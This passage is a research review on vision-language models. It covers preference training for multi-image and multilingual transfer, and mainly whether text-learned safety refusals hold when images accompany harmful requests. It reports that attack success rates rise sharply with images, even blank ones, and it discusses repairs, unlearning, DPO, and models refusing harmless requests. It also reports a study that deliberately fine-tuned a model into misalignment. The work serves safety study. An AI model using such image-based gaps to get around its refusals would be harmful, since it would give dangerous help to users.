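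Questions about several images are a harder test of transfer. Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) report in *S2H-DPO* that LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 43.7% on three multi-image benchmarks. Versions trained on single-image preferences scored lower, at 41.6% with HA-DPO and 26.4% with POVID. The POVID version scored 21.4% on NLVR2, a true-or-false benchmark where guessing would give about 50%, so it may have failed to answer in the required form rather than misunderstood the images.

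Shukla and colleagues then made preference pairs for three kinds of question: those about one named image, those comparing named images, and those that require finding the right image, such as the one containing a peacock. DPO on all three kinds raised LLaVA's average to 49.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised it to 46.9%, so DPO accounted for less than half of the improvement. DPO on comparison questions alone reached 48.1%, so there is little evidence that the model needed all three kinds.

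Finding the right image remained difficult. When asked which of three to five images contained an object, the trained model was right 31% of the time, up from 24%. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time if sets of three, four and five images were equally common.

### Image preferences in other languages

These experiments provide almost no evidence about other languages, because nearly all their benchmark questions are in English. Wadhawan and colleagues describe their work as preference alignment in English. A model that has learned from English pairs not to invent a sink in a kitchen might still invent one when describing the same kitchen in Swahili.

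A direct test of transfer across languages would be to train a model with DPO on English preference pairs about images, then ask it about the same new photographs in English and Swahili. Swahili speakers would need to check the answers against the photographs.

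## Whether safety training on text holds when the input includes an image

Most vision-language models start from a chat model trained on text to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals often fail when the input includes an image, and teaching a model to read images can also weaken its refusals of text-only requests. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in Llama 2 Chat 7B. After vision was added, the model's average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text tests, and it was 96.2% on tests with images.

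### Adding vision to Llama 2

Lee and colleagues used LLaVA's training recipe, whose second stage also updates the language model. To rule out harmful training data as the cause, they removed every example that a text or image classifier flagged as unsafe. They then used the Llama Guard 3 model to classify answers as safe or unsafe. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

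| Training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, no vision | 10.4 | not applicable | 68.0 |
| Vision added | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Vision mixed with image safety examples | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Vision, then image safety examples | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

The model's average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language stayed at 51.4% after vision training, so the training did not make it worse in general. Some of the lost refusals also mattered little, because the original model had refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. The text average mostly reflects a set of adversarial requests, on which the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On the other text test, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

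Mixing safety examples that contained images into the vision training fixed the model's failures on the image tests, but nearly half the text attacks still succeeded. Adding the examples after the vision training fixed the failures on both images and text, but the model then refused almost three-quarters of the harmless requests.

### Eroded refusals and unfamiliar inputs

The text tests contain no images, so the rise to 54.4% must come from further training eroding the model's refusals. The 96.2% on the image tests may also arise because the model never learned to refuse requests that include images. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure this second effect, because the image tests contain different requests.

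Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, kept the content more constant between text and images. They had a model caption 20,531 images in seven categories, including guns, knives and pornography. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the image or its caption. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, calculated here as a simple average over the seven categories.

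| Vision-language model | Captions, original language model | Captions, after adding vision | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 7B | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen 7B | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

InstructBLIP is the most informative case because vision training can't have weakened its refusals. Its language model is frozen, as Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. It handled harmful captions about as well as the original language model did, but almost never responded safely to the images. An unfamiliar kind of input is therefore enough to make refusals learned from text fail.

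Two of the seven categories are alcohol and cigarettes, and many people would want a model to describe a photograph of a cigarette. The gap between captions and images is still meaningful because the same standard applied to both.

All three models still refused harmful text, unlike Llama 2. This difference may be partly due to the adversarial requests in Lee and colleagues' tests, since a model could lose its weaker refusals and still recognise an obviously harmful caption.

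Lee and colleagues also tried to prevent the erosion by freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2, which earlier research had linked to refusals. This lowered the attack success rate from 58.6% to 41.3% on text but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on images, which were still an unfamiliar input. These baselines differ slightly from the main results. Freezing the earlier or later layers instead did not help.

### Does an image shift the whole request?

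One explanation is that adding any image moves the model's internal representation of a request away from the region where it learned to refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 1,110 harmful questions. Each question comes with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it, so the harm is in the text. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

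| Input | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Question and caption | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Question and picture | 61.5 | 31.8 |
| Question and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Question and picture with noise | 57.2 | 32.9 |
| Question and picture, after the repair below | 3.2 | 0.8 |

A blank image did about as much harm as a real one, so the picture's content can't be the main problem. Liu and colleagues also plotted the models' hidden states, and inputs with images formed separate clusters from those without. This separation is weak evidence by itself, because any working model must represent whether it has received an image.

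Their repair is a better test, because it changes the hidden states and measures what happens to the answers. It requires no training. Let $h(x,\mathcal{I})$ be the hidden state for question $x$ and picture $\mathcal{I}$, and let $\mathcal{I}_0$ be a meaningless image. The corrected state is

$$h^* = h(x,\mathcal{I}) + \alpha\big[h(x)-h(x,\mathcal{I}_0)\big]$$

The bracket estimates what the mere presence of an image removes from the state. If a meaningless image lowers one component from 5 to 2, then with $\alpha=1$ the repair adds 3 back to that component when the real picture is present. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

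In the 7B model, the repair closed about 98% of the gap between asking the question with a picture and without one. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points. The smaller gap supports the explanation, but only for harmful text beside a harmless picture. The repair may work by making the model respond as if there were no picture, which would not help when the harm is visible only in the picture.

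The repair may also encourage refusals more generally. On another set of harmful requests, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of the requests alone, 21.5% with a picture, and 4.6% with a picture after the repair. The repaired model was safer with a picture than the original was on text alone, so the repair did more than undo the picture's effect.

### Image and text in the layers where refusals arise

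Xu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the instruction is ordinary and the harm is in the picture. They first looked for the layers where a refusal begins. At each layer $j$, they calculated which next word $w$ the model would predict from its hidden state so far, and compared this with the previous layer:

$$D_j(w)=\log\frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

The start of a refusal was defined as the first layer where a word such as "sorry" had the largest increase of any word. Attention to the harmful words in a caption peaked around the same layers. Blocking that attention in those layers reduced refusals more than blocking it in other layers.

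In these layers, the hidden states for an image and its caption were much less similar than CLIP's representations of the same pair. Similarity scores from two different networks are not strictly comparable, so this difference alone doesn't show that the match is too poor. The researchers therefore added the caption's average hidden state to the image's hidden states. Safe responses to harmful images increased, and the increase was largest when the state was added in the layers where refusals begin. But the added state also carries information from the caption, so the model may have refused because it had in effect received a description of the image, not because the two representations now matched.

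Xu and colleagues then developed TGA, a vision training method that rewards the model for representing an image like its caption at every layer, with a related text from a large collection as a guide. A TGA model built on Mistral 7B responded safely to 21.2% of the harmful images on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which is built on the same language model. Mistral 7B itself had responded safely to 33.8% of the captions, so TGA closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between LLaVA-1.6's safe response rate on images and Mistral's on captions.

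Some of the improvement may come from the retrieved text, which the model can also use when it answers, since the collection it retrieves from included 5,000 harmful texts. Without the retrieved text, TGA still beat an ordinary LLaVA model, but by a smaller margin.

### Unlearning harmful answers from text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found much stronger transfer from text to images. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain answers. For a harmful request $x_h$, with $\ell(y)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_h)$, the loss is

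$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\ell(y_{\text{harmful}})+\ell(y_{\text{refusal}})+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model, $\pi_0$. The researchers started from finished vision-language models and trained adapters only in the language model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5 7B, as judged by Llama Guard.

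| Training | Text test | First image test | Second image test | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | none |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, images and text | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, more varied images and text | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

After text-only unlearning, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on every text and image test, for both this model and LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed.

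Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal data offers no benefit, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their image data for unlearning was small and covered fewer harms, which they give as the reason for its poorer results. With more varied image data, even supervised fine-tuning nearly matched text-only unlearning on the first image test. A fair comparison would cover the same harms with and without images.

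### Why the order of training may matter

Chakraborty and colleagues did their safety training after the model had learned to read images, whereas Llama 2's safety training came before. Doing it after probably helps, because no later vision training can weaken the new refusals and because the text training changes weights that the model already uses for images.

Adding an image to a harmful request, like translating it into Swahili, may lower the model's internal harm score for the request below its threshold for refusing, for example from 8 to 4 when the threshold is 5. If training on text lowers the threshold to 3, the model will refuse both versions, even though it represents images the same way as before. If training instead raises the text version's score from 8 to 10, the model will still answer the image version, whose score is still 4.

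Balaji and colleagues found something like the lower threshold in LLaVA-1.5. After text-only unlearning, the attack success rate on images fell from 86% to 1%, but the model's internal representations of harmful images barely changed (similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change). So refusals can carry over to images without the model's representations of images and text becoming more alike. Both representation accounts may therefore explain how refusals fail without describing the only way to restore them.

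Text-only unlearning cut attack success on images to below 5% in LLaVA, and also in InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in other ways. Transfer from images to text was weaker. Llama Guard judged 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to harmful text requests unsafe after unlearning with images, compared with 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP, although this test had only 72 requests. Training only the vision encoder or the connecting layers made no difference to safety on text requests, so transfer to text depends on training the language model.

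Transfer to images was not as strong on a more varied set of 90 image tests. After text-only unlearning, 58% to 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and Llama Guard classified 16% to 39% as unsafe. The refusal-phrase figures overstate the harm because they include garbled answers. Llama Guard's figures are probably too low, since it missed 74% of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe after unlearning.

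Balaji and colleagues reduced Llama Guard's figure to zero by training only the parts of the language model that most affect the other modality. But they chose each model's best setting using results on the same 90 tests.

### The closest test with DPO

Unlearning and DPO are different methods, so good results with one don't guarantee good results with the other. Lee and colleagues ran the closest test of DPO, starting from two models that could already process images. They trained one copy of each model on text-only safety pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset and another on image pairs from SPA-VL. All figures are percentages.

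| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B with vision | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| After DPO on text pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| After DPO on image pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |
| Vicuna 7B with vision | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 |
| After DPO on text pairs | 47.7 | 89.9 | 29.5 |
| After DPO on image pairs | 33.9 | 21.3 | 57.0 |

After text-only DPO, about nine in ten attacks with images still succeeded. This DPO was done after vision training, so the order of training can't by itself explain why text-only unlearning did so well.

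Percentages understate the transfer, though. Before DPO, Tülu 2 gave about 21 harmful answers for every safe one on the image tests. Text-only DPO halved this ratio to about 10, and on the text tests it reduced the ratio by a factor of 2.6. For Vicuna, the ratio fell by a factor of 4.0 on images and only 1.6 on text. Some of the effect carried over to images, but the models had given harmful answers so often before DPO that it made little practical difference.

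The text pairs also had less effect than the image pairs on the text tests, so they may have been weaker safety training. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, whereas the unlearning loss keeps penalising the harmful answer with the same weight. This could help unlearning work on images where the model starts far from refusing, but none of these studies compared the two losses on the same data.

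Training on the image pairs may have partly taught the models to react to dangerous-sounding words. That would explain why it greatly reduced attack success on tests without images and more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Li and colleagues, who worked on blind preference optimisation, observed that multimodal models are sometimes so sensitive to safety-related wording that they ignore the picture. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) argues that existing safety datasets encourage such shortcuts because they rarely keep the text fixed to isolate the image's effect. Its own pairs combine visual contexts with opposite safety labels.

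None of these studies ran a like-for-like test of DPO. Such a test would use the same harmful requests and answers as text pairs and as image pairs, and apply text-only DPO both before and after vision training. Balaji and colleagues list preference optimisation among the methods that still need study. The result would matter for models such as Apertus 1.5, whose developers use only text for DPO although the model already reads images.

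### Do tests on text understate the problem?

Testing a vision-language model only on text may miss serious faults. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately damaged Gemma 3 4B by fine-tuning it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then tested it on unrelated prompts, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, which included harmful, biased and deceptive answers. The average score was 41.2 on text prompts and 70.7 on prompts with images. With the smallest adapters used in fine-tuning, the scores were 1.2 and 39.1, so text-only tests would have found almost no misalignment.

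The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because the harmful training examples all included images, so the image tests resembled them more than the text tests did. The text and image prompts also differed in content. The judge's instructions treated misdescribing a picture as a possible sign of misalignment, and one answer that invented a skydiving scene scored 95, although that may be mainly a hallucination. The paper also gives the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment with larger adapters and only 10% harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

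*MSTS* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it pairs each of 400 image prompts with a text version that has the same meaning. The model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the image prompts and 2.5% of the text versions, a difference of about three times its standard error. Another 9.0% of its answers to the image prompts were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% for text. If a model avoids harmful answers because it misunderstands the picture, improving its vision could make it less safe unless its refusals improve too.
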